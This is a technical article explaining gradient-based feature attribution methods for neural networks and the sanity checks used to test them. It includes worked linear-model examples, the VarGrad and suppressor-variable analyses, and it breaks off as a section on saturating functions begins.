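# Which gradient-based feature attribution methods pass basic sanity checks

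## How gradient attribution scores are computed and what a sanity check tests

Gradient-based feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine learning model, usually a neural network. Each method takes one input, such as a photograph that the network has labelled "gazelle", and returns a list of numbers called an attribution. The list has one number per input feature (for a photograph, one per pixel), meant to show how much that feature mattered to the label. For images, people usually display the attribution as a saliency map, a picture in which the important pixels are bright.

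There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order). One basic sanity check tests whether a method gives different scores for a trained network and a random one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass this check, while the popular guided backpropagation fails it. Scores built from the variance of gradients are harder to judge. They are zero for every feature of a simple linear model, yet Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found them to be among the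 few that beat a random guess at which pixels an image classifier needs.

### The model and its derivatives

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the brightness values of the pixels, and outputs one score per class. The raw score for class $c$ is the logit, written $f_c(x)$, or $f(x)$ when the class is clear. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods mostly work on the logit. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, which is the reason *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave for using logits to generate an image typical of a class.

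The network has layers of units between the input and the logit. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result $z$ through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases.

The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the logit changes as feature $i$ changes slightly, with all other features held fixed. If it equals 3, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives. A ReLU network is differentiable (these derivatives exist) at almost every input. The exceptions are the kinks, where some unit's $z$ is exactly zero. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. It starts with a signal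 of 1 at the logit and carries it down layer by layer, multiplying it by the weights and, at each ReLU, by 1 if the unit was active ($z > 0$) and by 0 otherwise.

A single unit can show how the methods differ. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a ReLU with a bias of −10, so that $f(x) = \max(0, x - 10)$. The output is 2 and the derivative is 1 at $x = 12$, and both are 0 at $x = 8$.

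### Scores built from the gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

$$E^{\text{grad}}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues justify using gradients as attribution scores by arguing that, near any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model. The weights of that linear model are the network's partial derivatives with respect to the pixels, and the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is.

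Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$E^{\text{GI}}_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the single ReLU at $x = 12$, this gives a score of 12, although the output is 2. The difference comes from the bias of −10, which gets no score because it is not a feature. The score also jumps at the threshold, from 0 at $x = 9.99$ to 10.01 at $x = 10.01$.

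Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids that jump by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

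$$E^{\text{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example, the gradient is 0 between 0 and 10 and 1 between 10 and 12. Its average is one sixth, and multiplying that by the input, 12, gives a score of 2, which equals the output. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network, and Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps from a black image.

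A different worry led to SmoothGrad. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took an image and moved it a very short way in a random direction, so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel nevertheless swung sharply along that path. If the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident of where the point lies, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes an attribution $E$ for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

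$$E^{\text{SG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} E_i(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $g_n$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues got their best maps with $\sigma$ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no quantitative measure of quality.

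Two relatives use the same noisy copies but summarize them differently. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares, and VarGrad takes the variance:

$$E^{\text{SG}^2}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} E_i(x + g_n)^2, \qquad E^{\text{Var}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(E_i(x + g_n) - E^{\text{SG}}_i(x)\big)^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives $E^{\text{Var}} = E^{\text{SG}^2} - (E^{\text{SG}})^2$. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are therefore nearly equal when the noisy attributions average to nearly zero. Hooker and colleagues observed that for many images the mean gradient is small compared with the mean squared gradient.

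The single ReLU shows what each method measures, using the gradient as $E$ and noise with $\sigma = 2$. At $x = 12$, the unit is active in about 84 percent of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared both give 0.84, and VarGrad gives $0.84 \times 0.16$, or about 0.13. At $x = 8$, the unit is active in 16 percent of the copies, so SmoothGrad drops to 0.16, but VarGrad is still 0.13. At $x = 30$, far from the kink, SmoothGrad is 1 and VarGrad is almost 0. VarGrad measures how much the slope changes near the input, regardless of how steep it is, so it is zero in a linear model, where the slope is constant.

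Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that is the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code, so results reported as "SmoothGrad" may be for the squared version.

All three methods are wrappers. The $E$ in their formulas can be the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or anything else that returns one number per feature. Hooker and colleagues applied each of the three wrappers to each of three base methods. The choice of base method can matter a great deal. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, every noisy copy has the gradient $w_i$, so the variance is zero. Gradient times input is $w_i (x_i + g_i)$ on a noisy copy, and its variance is $\sigma^2 w_i^2$, which is zero only for features that the model ignores. A claim about VarGrad is therefore incomplete unless it names the base method. When no base method is named, VarGrad means the variance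 of the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, also uses true gradients but stops partway down the network. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. The last such layer outputs a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, and each grid records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of a map, averages over the $Z$ cells to get one weight for the whole map, and adds up the maps with those weights:

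$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E^{\text{CAM}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only regions that push the class score up. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the map sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, two standard networks of the time), so software has to enlarge it to lay it over the image.

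### Methods that change the backward pass

Another group of methods works backward through the network as backpropagation does but changes the rule at the nonlinear units. Deconvolution comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Springenberg and colleagues (2014) proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what activates units in the higher layers. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules for splitting a classifier's decision into contributions from single pixels. LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backward so that, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the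 relevances in every layer add up to that score.

These methods look quite different in their original papers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) presents the rules for the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation side by side. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that DeepLIFT (with its "Rescale" rule) and one common form of LRP (the $\epsilon$-rule) can be written in the same form. In the table, $R$ is the signal that arrives at a unit from above, $z$ is the unit's input in the forward pass, $\phi$ is its nonlinear function, and $z'$ is its input when the network runs on the baseline.

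| Method | Signal that continues downward | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| Deconvolution | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 | none |
| LRP ($\epsilon$-rule) | $R \cdot \phi(z)/z$ | multiply by $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $R \cdot \big(\phi(z) - \phi(z')\big)/(z - z')$ | multiply by $x_i - x'_i$ |

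The first three rows are for ReLU units. In a pure ReLU network, the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ in the LRP row is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, just like the derivative. The $\epsilon$-rule therefore equals gradient times input, apart from the small stabilizing term that gives the rule its name. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at a point with the slope between two points. For the single ReLU with a baseline of 0, the inputs to the unit are $z = 2$ and $z' = -10$, the ratio is $2/12$, and the score is 2, the same as Integrated Gradients reached with many steps. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT often approximates Integrated Gradients well, though not in networks that multiply features together.

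Deconvolution and guided backpropagation make more drastic deletions. Suppose the unit counts against the class, so that $f(x) = -\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 12$ the gradient is −1, but both methods discard the negative signal that reaches the unit, so the feature scores 0. Both can therefore miss evidence against a class, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. Deconvolution can also give a nonzero score where the gradient is 0. If $f(x) = \max(0, x - 10)$ and $x = 8$, the unit is off and a small change in $x$ doesn't affect the output, yet deconvolution gives a score of 1. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that neither method computes a true gradient.

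Researchers often combine guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the coarse Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, has fine detail and also depends on the class, but any flaw in the guided backpropagation map carries over to it.

### Signs, sensitivity and contribution

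Most of these scores can be positive or negative. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score, and a negative gradient means that brightening it would lower the score. A signed map shows the two in different colours, while an absolute-value map shows only the size. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and, for colour images, used the largest value across the three channels at each pixel. SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad and Grad-CAM never produce negative scores, so their signed and absolute-value maps are identical.

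Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues note that handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient indicates the class. In ordinary photographs, a white ball on a dark background tends to give positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though both are balls, and taking absolute values gave clearer pictures. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. The choice can also change the result of a sanity check, because two maps with the same bright regions but opposite signs are identical in absolute value and opposed when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues computed their rank correlations both ways for this reason.

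An attribution score can measure how sensitive the output is to a feature or how much the feature contributes to the output, and these two measures can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$. The output is far more sensitive to $x_2$, because each extra dollar there adds \$10 to the prediction. But if the person has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final sum and the second only \$10,000. The gradient and SmoothGrad of the gradient measure sensitivity, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP measure contribution.

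A feature's contribution is always measured against a baseline, even if the baseline is not stated. Gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. If black is coded as 0, a black pixel therefore always scores zero, so a black ball on a white background gets no attribution even when the network correctly recognizes it. Smilkov and colleagues, who describe this case, also warn that multiplying by the input can make edges from the image appear in the attribution map even if the gradient has none.

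Both questions are about the model, so answering them does not show what would happen in the world if someone changed what a feature records. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing the model's behavior with effects in the world a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

### What a sanity check can show

An attribution for a real image classifier can't be checked against the correct scores, because no one knows them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Even a map that looks wrong is weak evidence against the attribution method, since the network itself may be relying on the wrong pixels.

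Looking at saliency maps is a poor substitute for a sanity check. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no network or training data, and found some of them strikingly similar. Ancona and colleagues also warn that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations, even over ones that reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

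A sanity check tests whether an attribution method violates a condition that any acceptable attribution would have to meet. Passing does not show that the attributions are correct. Adebayo and colleagues describe every explanation method as having invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that do not affect its output. If the intended use needs the output to respond to such a change, the method is unfit for that use. They give the example of someone who assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a model on the result, and gets the same explanations as before. In that case, the explanations did not depend on the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

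A sanity check can rule out an attribution method but can't show that the method is useful. For example, a method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and report the output as scores. Those scores would be useless, but the method would pass a check for dependence on the weights because its scores would change completely whenever the weights changed. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the formal axioms that many attribution methods satisfy as necessary and desirable but possibly not sufficient for a useful explanation.

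Failing a check counts against a method only for a stated purpose. A map that does not depend on the trained weights cannot help anyone debug them, but Adebayo and colleagues concede that it may still carry information about the network's architecture. The plain gradient's scores do not add up to the output, so they cannot account for each feature's contribution, but this is not a flaw when they are used to measure sensitivity.

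The main checks are these:

- Compute attributions for a linear model of four variables with known coefficients, and see whether the scores separate the variables it uses from those it ignores.
- Take a function that has gone flat at the input, and see whether a feature that changed the output still gets a nonzero score.
- Build two networks that compute the same function in different ways, and see whether their attributions agree.
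- Replace a trained network's weights with random ones, and see whether the attribution changes (the weight randomization test).
- Train one network on true labels and another on shuffled labels, and see whether their attributions differ (the label randomization test).
- Delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image, train a new network on what remains, and see how far its accuracy falls.
- Construct a dataset whose labels depend on features that the builder planted, and see whether the scores land on them.
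- Run comparable checks on language models, where words or pieces of words take the place of pixels.

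## A linear model with known coefficients

The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of its features, so anyone who knows the coefficients knows exactly what each feature does. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, point out that a linear model is itself a very simple neural network. They argue that an attribution method should work there before anyone relies on it for a network with millions of weights. Take a model with four features:

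$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0x_3 + 0.5x_4$$

The model uses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ and ignores $x_3$. At the input $x = (1, 4, 2, 0)$, the output is $3 - 8 + 0 + 0 = -5$. The baseline is all zeros and gives an output of 0.

### Scores for the four features

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
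| Integrated Gradients | 3 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VarGrad of gradient times input | $9\sigma^2$ | $4\sigma^2$ | 0 | $0.25\sigma^2$ |

The gradient is the list of coefficients, so it is the same at every input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and therefore gives the same scores. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients, which removes the minus sign of $x_2$ and increases the ratios between scores. For example, $x_1$ has 6 times the gradient of $x_4$ but 36 times the squared score.

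Gradient times input gives scores that sum to −5, the model's output. It ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$ by magnitude, while the gradient ranks $x_1$ first. It also gives $x_4$ a score of zero because $x_4$ is zero at this input, so the scores here don't distinguish a feature the model uses from one it ignores. This result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of all ones, Integrated Gradients gives $(0, -6, 0, -0.5)$. Now $x_4$ gets a nonzero score, $x_1$ gets zero, and the scores still sum to the change in output, from 1.5 at the baseline to −5 at the input.

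Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, the $\epsilon$-rule of LRP and occlusion (setting one feature to zero and recording the change in output) also agree with gradient times input on a linear model. They found that all the methods gave equivalent scores on a very shallow network that classified film reviews and behaved almost linearly.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution change the backward pass only at ReLU units. A linear model has none, so both methods reduce to the gradient, as Kindermans and colleagues note. Adebayo and colleagues left guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM out of their analysis of linear models because they considered both undefined there. They were right only about Grad-CAM, which needs a convolutional layer.

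The same analysis mistakenly gives Integrated Gradients for a linear model as $(x - x') \odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The factor of one half comes from integrating $w\alpha$ along the path, but the gradient of a linear model is $w$ at every point, so its average is also $w$ and the factor should be one. With one half, the scores in the example would be $(1.5, -4, 0, 0)$, which sum to −2.5 and break completeness. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the error does not affect the paper's conclusions.

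So many methods agree because three common requirements leave only one possible answer for a linear model, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. The requirements are completeness, the dummy property (which they call "sensitivity") and linearity, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The example splits into the one-feature models $3x_1$, $-2x_2$ and $0.5x_4$. In the model $-2x_2$, the dummy property gives the other three features zero, so completeness gives all of the −8 to $x_2$. By linearity, the scores for the three models add up to $(3, -8, 0, 0)$. For smooth nonlinear models, the paper bounds how far the scores can depart from this form, under an additional continuity assumption. The bound shrinks to zero as the model becomes linear.

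### Why VarGrad gives zero

The VarGrad row would be all zeros for any linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ on every noisy copy of the input, so its variance is zero regardless of the input, noise level or number of samples.

VarGrad therefore meets the dummy property, since $x_3$ gets zero. This also holds for nonlinear models, because if the output never depends on a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero on every noisy copy and has no variance. But in a linear model the used features also get zero, so VarGrad gives $x_1$, which has the largest coefficient, the same score as $x_3$, which the model ignores.

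VarGrad also fails sensitivity. The input $(1, 4, 2, 0)$ and the baseline $(0, 4, 2, 0)$ differ only in $x_1$, and the output rises from −8 at the baseline to −5 at the input. Sensitivity therefore requires a nonzero score for $x_1$, but VarGrad gives it a score of zero.

VarGrad can also misrank features when a model is only partly linear. In $f(x) = 100x_1 + \max(0, x_2)$, the slope of $x_1$ is always 100, so VarGrad gives $x_1$ a score of zero. At $x_2 = 0$, the slope of $x_2$ is 1 on about half of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, so VarGrad gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25, although $x_2$ has far less effect on the output. Adebayo and colleagues cite an analysis by Seo and others, which found more generally that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Slopes change a great deal in deep image classifiers, so VarGrad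 can still be informative there.

### Taking the variance of something else

The problem disappears if VarGrad is applied to gradient times input instead of the plain gradient, because the variance for feature $i$ is then $\sigma^2 w_i^2$. In the example, the variances are $\sigma^2 \times (9, 4, 0, 0.25)$, which rank the features by the size of their coefficients and are zero only for $x_3$. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same variances.

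On a linear model, though, these scores equal SmoothGrad-Squared multiplied by $\sigma^2$. They are also less exact, because the user estimates a variance from a limited number of noisy copies. With 50 copies, a typical score is off by about 20 percent, while SmoothGrad-Squared is exact with one. Gradient times input measures contribution, but its variance measures sensitivity because it doesn't depend on the input's own value, so $x_4$ gets a positive score even though it contributes nothing at this input.

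The scores also depend on units. If $x_1$ is a length, converting it from metres to centimetres reduces its coefficient from 3 to 0.03. With the same noise level, the score falls by a factor of 10,000, although the model makes the same predictions. This matters little for images, because pixels share one scale, but it can change how features rank in a table of mixed measurements.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the variance of the output instead of the variance of the gradient. It adds noise to the features around one input and measures the variance of the output. It then fixes one feature at its true value and measures how much that variance falls. The reduction can depend on which other features are already fixed, so VARSHAP averages it over all possible sets of fixed features, using the weights of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout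 among players.

In a linear model with independent noise, the averaging makes no difference. If feature $i$ has noise variance $v_i$, the variance of the output is the sum of $w_i^2 v_i$ over the features not yet fixed, and fixing feature $i$ always removes exactly its own term:

$$\Phi_i = -w_i^2 v_i$$

The minus sign appears because fixing a feature lowers the variance. If all four features have the same noise, VARSHAP's scores have the same magnitude as those from VarGrad of gradient times input. By default, however, Gajewski and colleagues make $v_i$ proportional to the variance of feature $i$ in the training data. The scores then don't depend on the feature's units, since changing metres to centimetres divides the coefficient by 100 and multiplies the feature's standard deviation by 100.

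The difference between output variance and gradient variance is clearest in a partly linear model. For $100x_1 + \max(0, x_2)$ at $x_2 = 0$, with equal noise on both features, VARSHAP gives $x_1$ a score of $-10{,}000\sigma^2$ and $x_2$ a score of about $-0.34\sigma^2$. It therefore ranks $x_1$ higher by magnitude, while VarGrad ranks $x_2$ higher. VARSHAP needs no derivatives, so it works on any model, but the number of feature sets to average over doubles with each added feature.

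### A feature with a large weight and no signal

The checks so far treat the coefficients as the right answer, at least for sensitivity. But a large coefficient does not always mean that a feature carries information about what the model predicts. Kindermans and colleagues show this with two features:

$$x_1 = y + \epsilon, \qquad x_2 = \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to predict, and $\epsilon$ is random noise unrelated to $y$. The signal $y$ enters the data along the direction $(1, 0)$, and the noise, called the distractor, enters along $(1, 1)$. The best linear model, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, has weights $(1, -1)$ and recovers $y$ exactly. $x_2$ contains no information about $y$, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as that of $x_1$, because subtracting $x_2$ removes the noise from $x_1$.

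Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a practical case in which a model might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and use a probe in an unaffected region only to cancel noise. An attribution method may then highlight both regions.

The distractor largely determines the weights, because they have to cancel the noise and pass the signal at full strength. If the noise is half as strong in $x_2$, the distractor direction becomes $(1, 0.5)$ and the weights become $(1, -2)$. Now $x_2$ has twice the weight of $x_1$ in magnitude, although the signal hasn't changed. The weights therefore describe how to extract the signal from the data, not where the signal is.

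Most methods in the table base their scores on the weights. If $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 3$, then $x = (4, 3)$ and gradient times input gives $(4, -3)$. If $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = -3$, then $x = (-2, -3)$ and gradient times input gives $(-2, 3)$. The signal and the output are the same in both cases, but both scores change sign because most of each score is noise that cancels in the sum. VarGrad gives $(0, 0)$, which is the desired answer for $x_2$ but the wrong one for $x_1$.

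### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

No method can find the signal direction from the weights alone, because many combinations of signal and noise lead to the same weights. It has to look at the data. Haufe, Meinecke and others proposed a way to do this for brain imaging in 2014, in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. For each feature, they compute how strongly it varies together with the model's output, and call the result the pattern:

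$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, f(x))}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

In the distractor example, the output equals $y$. The covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is the variance of $y$, and the covariance of $x_2$ with $y$ is zero, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, the true signal direction.

Kindermans and colleagues extended this to deep networks by treating each unit as a small linear model followed by a ReLU. The ReLU blocks negative values, so the weights need to cancel noise only when the unit is active. The method therefore estimates two patterns for each unit from the inputs it receives on training images, one for when the unit is active and one for when it is inactive. PatternNet then runs backpropagation with the patterns in place of the weights to produce an image of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution replaces each weight $w_i$ with $w_i a_i$ to produce a map of contributions.

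In the distractor example, $w_i a_i$ is $1 \times 1$ for $x_1$ and $-1 \times 0$ for $x_2$. At $x = (4, 3)$, where the output is 1, PatternAttribution gives $(1, 0)$ and gradient times input gives $(4, -3)$. Both sets of scores sum to the output, and both methods give zero to a feature with zero weight. By Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result, PatternAttribution must therefore violate linearity. It gives $(4, 0)$ for the model $x_1$ alone and $(0, -3)$ for $-x_2$ alone, which add up to $(4, -3)$, but it gives $(1, 0)$ for the combined model. The noise cancels only in the combined model, and a linear attribution method can't reflect this because it just adds the scores for the two parts.

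Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction removed little more of the predictive information than using random directions did, while the learned patterns removed far more. The patterns had an advantage because their formula optimizes this criterion, though the test images were not used for the fitting.

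A second test covered the image patch by patch, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence in its original answer fell. PatternAttribution caused the fastest drop when it allowed for the ReLU by using separate patterns for each unit's active and inactive states. With a single pattern per unit, its ranking of patches was only a little better than random.

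Gjølbye and colleagues later reported that both methods showed weaknesses on a nonlinear benchmark with features like $x_2$. PatternAttribution also does badly on tests that randomize a network's later layers.

### Later work on suppressor variables

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction when combined with other features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many attribution methods on simulated data with known suppressors, and found that LIME, SHAP, LRP and others failed to identify the suppressors as unimportant. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around one input, and SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values.

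Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived the scores by hand. Their data have one informative feature and one suppressor, with Gaussian noise that is correlated between the two. The weights of the best classifier are proportional to

$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_2 = -c \, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations. In one of their illustrations $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, which makes $w_2$ about −1.01. The suppressor has a slightly larger weight than the only feature that carries information.

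The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients wrongly contains squared inputs. The correct score, $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, is also nonzero unless the feature equals its baseline.) The linear pattern and PatternAttribution give the suppressor a score of zero, as does FIRM, which measures how much the average output changes with the value of one feature. All three use the correlations in the training data.

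Tests that remove features can't settle this question. Wilming and colleagues show that deleting the suppressor makes the classifier less accurate, because the classifier can no longer cancel the noise. A method that gives the suppressor a high score will therefore look faithful in such a test.

### Is it an error to score a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that for most of the purposes people have in mind, a method should give a nonzero score only to features that are statistically related to the target. They call this the statistical association property and propose it as a minimum requirement. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and age gets a score. A doctor who sees that score could wrongly conclude that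 the disease is related to age.

The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. A hiring model that puts weight on sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove the effect of sex from another feature. These call for opposite responses, but the attribution score alone does not distinguish them. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a similar problem with watermarks in images. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the label or only as a suppressor, and feature attributions alone do not show which.

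The counterargument is that the model does use the suppressor. Replacing $x_2$ with zero in the distractor example changes the output from $y$ to $y + \epsilon$, so an engineer who deleted $x_2$ because it scored zero would make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of every input the model uses, and that most existing methods aim to provide one.

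The disagreement is about what it means to change $x_2$. If the noise itself rises by 1, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues cite this kind of invariance to question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. If someone edits only the number in $x_2$, the output falls by 1, and this is what the gradient measures. The gradient's score of −1 therefore describes the function correctly, but it is not evidence that $x_2$ is related to $y$.

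Using the pattern instead can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose that every feature in the four-feature model has a variance of 1, and that $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$ and none with the others. The covariance of $x_3$ with the output is then $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$. The covariance of $x_2$ with the output is −2, so $x_3$ ranks above $x_2$ in magnitude, even though the model does not use $x_3$. The pattern therefore violates the dummy property, which every method in the table meets. PatternAttribution avoids this because it multiplies the pattern by the model's weight, which is zero for $x_3$.

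The statistical association property is also a problem when features matter only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which the target is the product of two independent features. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is related to the target on its own, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the example with values of 0 and 1, but then each feature is related to the target on its own.) A method with the property would have to assign both features zero importance.

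Gjølbye and colleagues handle such cases with a local version of the pattern, PatternLocal. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, as LIME does, and then uses training examples near that input to measure how each feature varies with the linear model's output. They use that output instead of the true labels because using the labels would explain the task and not the model. In their test problem, the label depends on the product of two hidden signals. Two features each contain one of the signals plus shared noise, and a third contains only the noise. LIME and the gradient gave the third feature substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it almost none and still scored the other two.

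On larger image benchmarks, PatternLocal did better overall than the other attribution methods. Simple edge detectors matched or beat it in one condition, where sharp-edged shapes appeared at random positions against correlated noise. PatternLocal also needs training data that resemble the input and are aligned with it, which is realistic for brain scans but less so for ordinary photographs.

Martin and Haufe instead use knowledge of causes. In their main example, a doctor testing for diabetes measures the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises the reading by 40 points, and so do 100 units of carbohydrate. A high reading after a large breakfast is therefore weaker evidence of diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. Someone could misread this as meaning that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

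The cc-Shapley method measures how much we would learn about diabetes from breakfast if someone had set glucose to the observed value, instead of how much we learn from breakfast after observing that value. Setting glucose by hand cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast carries no information about the disease and scores zero. To calculate this score, the user has to know which variables cause which, and in general can't learn that from the trained model or the data.

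## Saturating functions, baselines and models with identical predictions

In a linear model, each feature has the same slope everywhere, so the gradient at one point describes the whole function. Networks bend, and the gradient can then miss a feature that clearly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

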